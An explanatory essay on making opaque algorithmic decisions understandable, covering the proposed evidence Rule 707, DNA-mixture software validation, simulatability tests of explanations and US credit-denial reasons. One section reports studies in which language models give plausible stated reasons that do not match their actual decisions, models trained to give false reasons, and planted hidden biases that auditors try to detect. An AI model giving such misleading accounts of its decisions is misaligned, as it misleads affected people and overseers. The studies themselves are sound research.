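The version of Rule 707 that the committee published in August 2025 would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Such evidence would have to pass the four tests in Rule 702. The table applies these tests to an invented case in which a program has matched the defendant to a robber on a security video.

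| The evidence must | Question about the video match |
|---|---|
| Help the judge or jury to decide the facts | Is it in dispute who the robber was? |
| Rest on sufficient facts or data | Does the video show enough of his face? |
| Come from reliable principles and methods | How often does the program match the wrong person? |
| Reflect a reliable application of those methods to this case | Does the program work on dark footage from a high camera, like this video? |

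The party offering the evidence must convince the judge that it more likely than not passes all four tests. If the party succeeds, the jury hears the evidence and decides how much to believe it.

None of the tests requires anyone to understand how the program reached its conclusion. The committee addresses this in the accompanying note, which would guide judges but would not be part of the rule.

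### When nobody can explain the output

The May 2026 draft of the note covers systems for which "nobody is able to explain how the system has reached a result". The judge should then "in most cases" find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. But that party may overcome the problem by having an expert show how the machine was trained and that it has a low error rate. The party can use validation studies to prove the error rate.

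The committee therefore regards a missing explanation as a reason to doubt that the output is right, and good test results can remove that doubt. But CK had a right to understand the decision, so an accuracy figure could not have replaced the explanation.

The note compares these systems to a witness who relies on long experience. Even if she can't state a formula, she has to explain how her experience leads to her conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. An error rate seems a reasonable equivalent of that explanation for a machine, and many experienced witnesses probably couldn't say how often they are wrong.

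The words "through an expert" were not in the November 2025 draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025). In May 2026 the committee also rewrote the rule itself. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

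These two changes don't fit together well. The rule would sometimes let validation replace the expert, but the note seems to require an expert for the systems that nobody can explain. If so, the expert would have to defend the system's training and its test results, since she couldn't explain how it reached its conclusion.

### DNA mixtures and secret code

American courts have faced a similar choice for more than a decade in cases about mixed DNA. If several people have handled a gun, a swab from it may contain DNA from all of them. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how strongly the mixture points to a suspect. The result is a likelihood ratio:

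Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of it if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose that, before the test, the suspect and 1,000 other people were equally likely to be the contributor. A ratio of 1,000 then raises the probability that it was the suspect to only about one half, so it does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he handled the gun.

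Several courts have accepted validation studies without requiring access to a program's source code. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court admitted a TrueAllele result and reasoned that scientists can validate a program even if its code is secret. New York's highest court also accepted TrueAllele, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022).

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court came to the opposite conclusion about access. It ordered that a murder defendant's experts be allowed to examine TrueAllele's code, under an order protecting its secrecy, before the trial court decided whether the program was reliable. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, and the judges thought outsiders had to check it for faults to establish whether it carried out the underlying science correctly.

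This worry had some precedent. In an earlier federal case, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's laboratory to let the defence examine the code of another DNA program, FST. The defence expert found that FST left some data out of its calculations in a way users might not notice. Caproni was on the rules committee when it revised Rule 707 in May 2026.

Rule 707 would seldom apply to DNA results, because an analyst normally testifies about them as an expert under Rule 702. It would not bind state courts, although many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. But Rules 702 and 707 have the same four tests, so the note could still be a useful guide.

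The passage about unexplained systems doesn't quite cover programs like TrueAllele, whose designers can explain the statistical model but want to keep the code secret. A more relevant part of the May draft lists questions for judges to consider: whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it, for instance through research licences. The November draft did not include these questions. A judge could use them to hold a company's secrecy against it, though the note does not require disclosure of source code.

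Reading a program's code and testing the program reveal different faults. Someone reading the code may find an error that affects only unusual samples, which a validation study could easily miss. Testing is a better way to discover that the method itself is poor. In Houston, an economist read the code behind the teacher ratings and still couldn't recalculate them. The defence may therefore find a licence to run a DNA program on samples it chooses more useful than a supervised look at the code, and it could reasonably ask for both.

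### An error rate measured on the wrong mixtures

Validation is easier for DNA programs than for credit scores or liver allocation, because a laboratory can mix DNA from volunteers and know the right answer to every test. But the test mixtures have to resemble the sample in the case. Under the draft note, the court considers whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to those in the case.

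Suppose a laboratory uses a program to compare two-person DNA mixtures with 10,000 people whose DNA is not in them. The program wrongly links ten of these people to a mixture, an error rate of 0.1%. The laboratory then uses it to analyse a four-person mixture from a gun, and a technician tells the judge that the program is wrong in only one case in 1,000.

A simplified calculation shows why the figure may not apply. DNA tests use markers, which are places where people's DNA often differs, and each person has two variants at each marker. The calculation assumes that there are ten markers, each with ten equally common variants, and that the people in a mixture share no variants.

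| | Two-person mixture | Four-person mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Variants present at each marker | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chance that both of an outsider's variants are present at one marker | 16% | 64% |
| Chance that this happens at all ten markers | About 1 in 91 million | About 1 in 87 |

An outsider will almost certainly have some variant that rules him out of a two-person mixture, but about one outsider in 87 will have no variant that rules him out of a four-person mixture. Real programs do better because they also consider how much of each variant is in the sample, but measuring how much better requires a study of four-person mixtures.

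If the program's true error rate for four-person mixtures were 3%, and the police used it to compare the gun sample with 1,000 innocent people, the program would wrongly match about 30 of them, rather than the one the police would expect from the technician's figure.

The test mixtures should match the case in more than the number of people. The DNA should be similarly scarce or damaged, and the contributors' shares similarly unequal. Some of the non-contributors should be relatives of the contributors, since brothers share many genetic variants. The laboratory should use the same equipment, settings and version of the program as in the case.

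Courts have disagreed about how small a person's share of a DNA mixture can be for a program's result to be admitted. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the DNA that the prosecution attributed to the defendant made up about 7% of a three-person mixture. Scientific advisers to the US president had concluded in 2016 that published studies supported programs such as STRmix for three-person mixtures if the smallest share was at least 20%. The trial judge excluded the STRmix result. A federal appeals court overturned her decision, relying on peer-reviewed studies and the program's wide acceptance among forensic scientists.

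A validation study also needs enough tests. If a laboratory made only 50 comparisons with four-person mixtures and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In a real case, nobody knows for certain how many people contributed. An analyst estimates the number from the sample, and if four people's variants overlap, the mixture can look as if it came from three. If the laboratory always gave the program the correct number during testing, the study would not include this source of error.

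Even a study that matches the case exactly can't show whether someone mislabelled the swab or entered the wrong settings. Replication would catch the wrong settings, but the defence would need a second sample to detect a mislabelled swab, as did the air traffic controllers who wanted a retest.

### Too broad, too costly or unnecessary

The committee received 59 written comments on the published rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

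Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term includes technology that isn't AI. According to National Law Review, the American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply stricter standards to location data and surveillance footage, which they routinely admit.

In May 2026 the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It removed a vague exemption for "simple scientific instruments" and exempted facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. But its definition of AI is still very broad, covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That would include the invented lender's three-line rule if it ran on a computer.

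Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions". This seems better because it depends on what the computer contributes to the case rather than on the technology inside it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, made a similar distinction at the May meeting. An expert may be unnecessary when police software simply copies a phone, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships between people is doing an expert's work.

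National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that "Rule 707 hearings" would become routine, with disputes over training data, validation and error rates. People with little money could struggle to pay for the experts they need. The article also warns that companies may refuse to disclose their methods.

The committee has partly addressed this objection by allowing other proof in exceptional circumstances. Roth also pointed out that a party could probably "provide" an expert through a written statement, without calling her to testify in every case. A good validation study can be used in many trials, as long as its conditions match those of each case. Without the rule, there would still be a cost. If a prosecutor could present a program's output without showing that it is reliable, the defendant would have to pay an expert to show that it isn't.

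The US Department of Justice would prefer not to have Rule 707. In its 13-page letter, it predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". At the May meeting its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges can already require experts under their general powers to manage a trial, and that courts have not yet seen AI evidence offered without an expert. Owens replied that federal defenders are already seeing it. Roth said that under current law a judge could let a lay witness present a phone tool's analysis without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

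Shapiro and Roth may both be right about the law, since a judge can require an expert but it is not clear that she has to. How much this matters depends on how often parties offer machine output without an expert, which the two sides dispute. The American College of Trial Lawyers supports the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony, and without the rule a party could use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

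Others fear that the rule would make it *easier* to present AI evidence without an expert. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether the other side could properly test such evidence at trial with nobody to cross-examine. The committee considered requiring an expert in front of the jury too, but preferred to require one only for the judge's decision on admission, and even then not always. In its note, the committee accepts that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern" and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

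Such a warning is rather weak. In the invented DNA case, a lawyer could ask an expert whether the 0.1% came from two-person mixtures. If the jury heard only the output and the figure, the defence would have to find the mismatch itself and might need its own expert to explain it.

### From an 8–1 vote to a stalled proposal

The committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, approved publication. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

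On 7 May 2026 the drafting committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its members preferred the revised version but wanted to hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers before publishing it again. National Law Review reports that the Standing Committee sent the rule back for more study in early June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

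The specialists and lawyers appeared before the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. Members also considered a draft rule on deepfakes, fabricated recordings presented as real. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. He cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. According to Bellin, the states have not agreed on a solution either.

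## Predicting a model's output as a test of understanding

Researchers who develop post-hoc explanations often test whether people understand an opaque model by showing them an explanation of it and asking what the model will output for other cases. If people predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation has presumably taught them something about the model. An error rate doesn't measure this understanding, though it may convince a judge that a program is usually right.

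*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, the participant predicts the model's output for a given case. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees a case with its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case. The loan applicant would be doing counterfactual simulation if the lender left her to work out what one fewer application would have changed.

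The test measures how good the explanation is, not whether the model makes sensible decisions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, since it would turn away someone asking about bath bombs. But a person who knows the policy can predict every refusal, so it is an excellent explanation of the chatbot's decisions.

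### How to score an explanation

Participants can often predict a model's output fairly well without any explanation, so what matters is the improvement:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A five-point gain in accuracy is more impressive if there were only ten points left to gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 100% minus the accuracy without the explanation. The table shows both the gain and this ratio for three invented explanations.

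| Explanation | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 25% |
| B | 90% | 94% | 4 points | 40% |
| C | 75% | 70% | −5 points | −20% |

A corrects a quarter of the mistakes people would otherwise make, while C misleads them. We would miss this difference if we looked only at accuracy with the explanation, where A and C seem equally good.

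People can guess a model's output in several ways. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions two in its instructions to participants: expecting the same answer if the follow-up question is very similar to the first, and expecting the opposite answer if it reverses the conditions. A participant can also ignore the model and give the answer she believes is true. If the model is right 90% of the time and she knows the subject well, she will correctly predict about 90% of its outputs.

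Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiments to keep participants from predicting a model's output correctly without understanding the model. They chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and altered them so that the output changed half the time. In the forward test, they also asked participants to predict the output only for cases that had not been explained, because a LIME explanation includes the model's output.

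### Five methods, two clear successes

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing explanations.

The experiments compared five methods. LIME lists the most important factors, and Anchor gives conditions under which the output will very probably stay the same. Prototype shows a similar known example, and Decision Boundary changes the case step by step until the output flips. The fifth method combines the other four.

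Only two methods clearly helped, each in one setting. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. Prototype raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points, from about 63%. The margins of error were around nine points, so some of the other methods may also help a little.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the altered case right. The combined method was among the best rated but did not clearly improve students' predictions. A company that asks customers whether its explanations are helpful may therefore learn little about how well those customers understand the system.

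An explanation can fail to cover the case a person has to predict. The model had classed a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict whether the review would still count as positive after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed, but the explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet". The home-care patient whose path through the tree mentioned only eating had a similar problem.

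### Correct explanations that many people could not use

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they may not be faithful to the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much faithfulness matters to the people who read the explanations. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured overlay highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly determined the AI's decision.

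The researchers created the lines and the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly which part of each line mattered and could make the highlighting as accurate as they liked. The highlighting overlapped completely with that part for one group, and by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of another 20 without it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

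| Overlap with the part that mattered | Average accuracy | Participants who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when 70% or 55% of the highlighting was correct than when all of it was. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Every group saw some highlighting, so we can't tell whether poor highlighting was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

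In the first group, which saw fully correct highlighting, some participants predicted the model's output very well and others did little better than guessing, a split that the average accuracy obscures. A faithful explanation was evidently not enough for many participants. The highlighting showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. For the group with fully correct highlighting, we can compare these descriptions with how well participants had predicted the AI's output.

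| | Stated the rule | Did not state the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at least 80% correctly | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Predicted less than 80% correctly | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 14 | 37 | 51 |

Eleven of the good predictors, nearly half, could not state the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. They may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the shape of an abstract line is hard to describe. A participant who looks for a peak in the highlighted part and then answers "A" is following the rule, even if she later says something vague about trends. The researchers also counted a brief mention of "peaks" as correct, so some of the 14 credited with stating the rule may have understood less than it seems.

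People judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% overlap, which predicted little better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct highlighting. People's ratings of their understanding were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and mainly among those who predicted well. In practice, nobody tells users how correct an explanation is, so their confidence is a weak sign that the explanation has worked.

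### When a language model takes the test

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in place of participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to use explanations to predict the outputs of another with the same design. It justifies this by citing earlier work in which scores on such prediction tests rose and fell with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is. Given the ratings in the two experiments above, agreement with people's judgements is weaker support than agreement with their actual predictions would be.

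A more basic problem is that a language model standing in for a human tester may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends an earlier set of automated tests. In these tests, language models had to predict how other models classified texts, for example biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. A tester given a biography that mentions root canals can answer "dentist" without learning anything about the model it is supposed to predict.

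To find out how often this happens, the researchers gave testers only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the model's outputs. On several datasets the testers still predicted over 70% of the outputs. This is surprisingly high, because the model was wrong in half of the test cases, so a tester that always gave the true answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a tester must match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Perhaps some texts lead both programs to the same mistake.

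Explanations usually raised these scores slightly, but their content sometimes made no difference. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words like "scholarship" and "professor", while a better one linked it to "teeth" and "dentistry". Testers averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling testers to imitate the model generally made their predictions worse.

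Hiding the names of the classes, so that the tester has to answer "Class 0" or "Class 1", doesn't always stop the tester from simply solving the task. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation that gives each class's own name as the reason for it. This amounts to saying that someone is a surgeon because she is a surgeon, but when the names are hidden, it links "Class 0" to "surgeon", so the tester can solve the task again. The empty explanation scored higher than every real method that used concepts to explain the model.

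Two controls would reveal these shortcuts. One is a test without explanations or examples, which shows how much the tester can predict from its own knowledge. The other is the empty explanation that gives away the class names. If the tester predicts better with it than with the real explanations, the scoring rewards explanations for leaking the answer. The researchers also recommend including more of the model's mistakes and using tasks that a tester can't easily solve. Their testers were fairly small models that did not reason step by step before answering. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task by themselves, so the controls would still be necessary.

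### Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

Unlike a points table, a language model can give reasons for its own output. If asked whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon, it will give an answer and a fluent list of reasons. This is convenient for anyone who must explain a decision to the person it affects, but it is also risky because the reasons may sound plausible yet have had no influence on the model's answer.

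Mayne and colleagues tested the stated reasons of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee might leave. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two facts. They predicted first without the model's stated reasons and then with them. The test used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

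The reasons improved predictions for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. Reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was more capable. This suggests that the models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The predictors were language models, so they may have solved part of the task themselves, but they could do that equally well without the reasons, which should make the gain look smaller, if anything. It is unclear whether people would gain as much.

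Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have had no reason to expect this.

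That case suggests a hidden preference about gender, but such preferences do not seem to be the main problem. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the altered case changed the person's education, and about 1.25 times as likely when it changed occupation. Changing sex, race or age did not affect this likelihood. The models may simply be bad at describing how they weigh the most relevant facts, which is a problem for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

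### Planting a rule and trying to recover it

Nobody knows the true rule behind GPT-5.2's answers, so Mayne and colleagues could only test its reasons indirectly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead chose rules and trained 720 small language models to follow them. Each model answered yes or no to questions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Its rule was a decision tree that used only one to four of the ten facts it received about each case.

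Some models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, some learned to give none, and others learned to give false reasons based on facts that their rule did not use. For example, if a model's decision depended on whether logging was switched off, its explanation might instead cite a user's access to certain tools.

A language model acting as the tester saw ten cases with the model's answers and had to infer the rule. A second language model then applied that rule to new cases. Some testers also received the model's stated reasons, or the results of a method that examines the model's internal calculations. The table shows how many new answers the testers' rules predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

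| What the tester received | Models with true reasons | Models without reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten answers and the stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten answers and the best internal analysis | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

True reasons helped most, but testers still got nearly a fifth of the predictions wrong, probably because each reason covers only one path through the tree and ten cases may not include every path. With false reasons, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, which is within the margin of error. But false reasons misled testers about the rule, making them more likely to mention irrelevant facts.

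The best internal analysis, relevance patching, estimates how much each fact contributed to the answer. It was useful whether or not the model's statements about itself were true. Most of the other internal methods were no better than the ten answers alone. They tended to detect which facts the model was reading about rather than those that determined its answer.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, warn that the training in *Pando* had side effects. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give some behaviour to test ways of detecting it.) They examined 80 of the models without stated reasons and found they had become worse at ordinary conversation. When asked to explain a decision, such a model might produce no text. An ordinary model not trained to give reasons could probably say more, so the 76.4% in the middle column may be too pessimistic.

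Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a larger model that answered medical questions. One version tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only to pick the biased answer and did not train their reasoning. A language model acting as an auditor then questioned each of 163 such models and tried to identify its bias.

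Some models mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their stated reasoning for a biased answer, and others rarely did. The more often a model mentioned it, the more likely the auditor was to find the bias (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). This is worrying for anyone who relies on stated reasons to detect discrimination. Internal analysis helped the auditor find race bias, but one method made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

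Planted rules may also be easier to find than a model's natural habits. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two quantities in it were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

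Other language models were asked to predict, for thousands of such experiments, whether a given change would alter the behaviour. Three kinds of internal analysis did not improve the predictions compared with reading the original conversation, although the same kinds of tools had helped to uncover planted behaviour. The results of the analyses usually included both the feature that mattered (the names) and the behaviour (the mistake), but almost never the causal link between them. For one of the tools, the results included an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

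This suggests that an organisation can't assume internal analysis will make up for the unreliable reasons a model gives. It doesn't contradict the more hopeful results of Mayne and colleagues, who tested what models say about themselves rather than what others can read from their internals.

### Does prediction require understanding?

Hase and Bansal write that being able to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs indicates that a person understands why it produces its outputs. But someone with a long list of past outputs could predict well without being able to explain them. In *Pando*, a simple program that copied the answer from the most similar of the ten known cases was right about 65% of the time without identifying the rule. With thousands of known cases, it would probably do much better.

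Defenders of the test can reply that altered cases are harder to predict without understanding the rule. Suppose a clerk at our invented lender predicts each decision by looking up the past applicant who seems most similar. Older applicants usually have older accounts, so she does well by matching people on age. An experimenter then takes a refused 24-year-old and changes only her age, to 50. The clerk finds an approved 50-year-old on her list and predicts approval, but the computer still refuses, because the rule doesn't use age. To get such cases right consistently, she needs to know which facts the decision depends on.

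This reply seems right if the experimenter changes the right things. If all the altered cases also gave the 50-year-old an older account, the clerk would still pass. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real records to keep them realistic, but facts that usually go together will often still go together in such cases.

A large enough list of results would also let someone pass the test without understanding the rule. A clerk who had the result for each of the eight combinations in the lender's rule could predict every altered case, and it would be odd to deny that she understands the rule, since she could take in the whole list at a glance. With thirty conditions, the list would be far too long to read. A clerk who could search it by computer would never make a wrong prediction, but she might have no idea what usually gets people refused. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues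 did not let their predictors run the model on the altered text, which would have let them copy the answer.

The same researchers also trained models to predict how changes would affect their own answers. The models got better at it, even with kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and more mixed results.

Someone who predicts a model's output badly may still have understood something about it. In *Pando*, relevance patching made testers much better at naming the facts in a model's rule, but improved their predictions only modestly, because they still didn't know the exact thresholds. A loan applicant may likewise understand that the age of her account matters without knowing that the limit is five years. Mayne and colleagues mention another reason for bad predictions, taken from earlier work. Suppose a model's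 explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. Nothing is wrong with that explanation, but a person can't use it to predict whether the model will output that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless she also knows what weight the model would give for the bill.

The right test therefore depends on what a person wants to do. An applicant deciding whether to wait a few months before reapplying mainly needs to predict how the lender will treat her changed data. If she wants to object to the rule, she also needs to be able to state it. The 11 people who predicted the wavy lines well but couldn't state the rule would have managed the first task but not the second. Nine of them would have objected to a rule the lender didn't use.

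## US lending and the dispute over a single standard

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons. If the lender is a large bank, its supervisors also look for evidence that the model behind the refusal is well designed, tested and monitored. A model can meet either of these demands without meeting the other.

The applicant's right to reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Congress expected that requiring reasons would discourage lenders from discriminating and help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, described these aims in a 2022 circular on complex models, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, which it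 has since withdrawn.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Our invented lender would break the rules if it told its applicant only that she had 40 points and needed 70.

### Turning points into reasons

The official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to match the factors it scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. It accepts two methods of choosing them. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

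Suppose half of our lender's applicants are the under-25s from the earlier population simulation and half are the over-50s. Then 80% have missed no payments, 50% have an account older than five years, and 60% have made at most two loan applications. Of those who pass with exactly 70 points, 60% have made at most two applications but have a newer account, and 40% have an older account but have made more than two applications.

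| Condition | Our applicant | Average of those with 70 points | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Account older than five years | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| At most two applications | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Under both methods, her biggest shortfall is on applications (18 points), followed by the age of her account (12 or 15). The lender can write "number of recent loan applications" and "age of account". It doesn't have to say that she made too many applications or that her account was too new, because the commentary does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone. These reasons give less information than the EU court required in CK's case, and the applicant can't tell from them that one fewer application would have been enough.

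The order of the reasons also depends on the other applicants. If three quarters of them were over 50, both methods would put the age of her account first, even though neither her record nor the rule had changed.

The reasons also depend on how the lender assigns points. Suppose it gave 60, 40 and 20 points for the three conditions and set the threshold at 80. It would approve the same people as before. But everyone who scored exactly 80 would have few applications and a newer account, so the first method would list only her applications. The second would list her account first, because the average applicant gets 20 points for that condition and 12 for applications. This hardly matters with three conditions, since the notice has room for both reasons, but with 20 factors and room for four, the choice of method could determine which ones she hears about.

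The notice can also fail to show that one factor was enough for refusal. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, for example, it must disclose that factor. In our rule, a missed payment always leads to refusal, although the rule doesn't say so. Someone with a missed payment, a new account and three applications would see all three listed as reasons. She might then avoid applying for credit for a year without realising that the missed payment would still rule her out.

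When a lender refuses a loan after using a credit agency's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act usually requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries. These factors explain the agency's score and don't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

### When factors have no points of their own

A scorecard makes this fairly easy because its total is a sum, so each factor has its own shortfall. In a complex model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others. We can see this problem in the loan rule if we ignore its points and look only at whether it approves someone.

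We can start with a person who meets all three conditions and change her details one at a time until she matches our applicant, who meets only the first. If we make her account newer first, the lender still approves her and refuses her only when we add a third application, so the application seems to be the reason. If we add the application first, the lender refuses her only when we make the account newer, so the account seems to be the reason.

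SHAP, which produced two of the explanations in the experiment with GDPR lawyers, averages the effect of each factor over all possible orders in which the factors can change. Here it would split the blame equally between the account and the application. This convention is sensible, but the result still depends on which approved person is used for comparison. If we started with an approved person who had an old account and three applications, the account would get all the blame. Ten factors can change in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually have to take shortcuts.

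Correlated factors cause a further problem. A program that changes one factor and holds the others fixed may create a hypothetical 22-year-old who has had a credit card for 15 years. The model will return a score for her, but nobody like her was in the data, so the score may be meaningless.

The CFPB warned in a 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said lenders must be able to validate these approximations, and that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. One partial check is to improve all the factors stated in the denial notice together and rerun the real model. If the model still rejects the applicant, the notice has probably left out something important.

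A lender can identify the right factor and still describe it badly. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gave the example of a model that rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender might believe that profession matters because it affects future income, but "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of the shops she used could not simply write "purchasing history". If the real reason was missing from the CFPB's sample form, the lender could not tick the closest box instead.

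### The circulars are gone, but the duty remains

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing which documents to keep. The official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), contains no challenge to the conclusions of any of the documents.

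The Act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted, still require specific reasons, so it does not follow that a lender may now plead that its model is too complicated. "The law is still the law," said Diane Thompson of the NCLC, a consumer advocacy organisation. The NCLC points out that companies still risk private lawsuits. But lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's clearest statement on opaque models, and a court could interpret the law differently.

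The CFPB has also changed Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the statement of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. Without that test, a lender has less legal reason to run a population simulation like the one that revealed our loan rule's age gap, and an applicant whose notice says "age of account" can't discover the gap from that notice.

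### What a bank's supervisors look for

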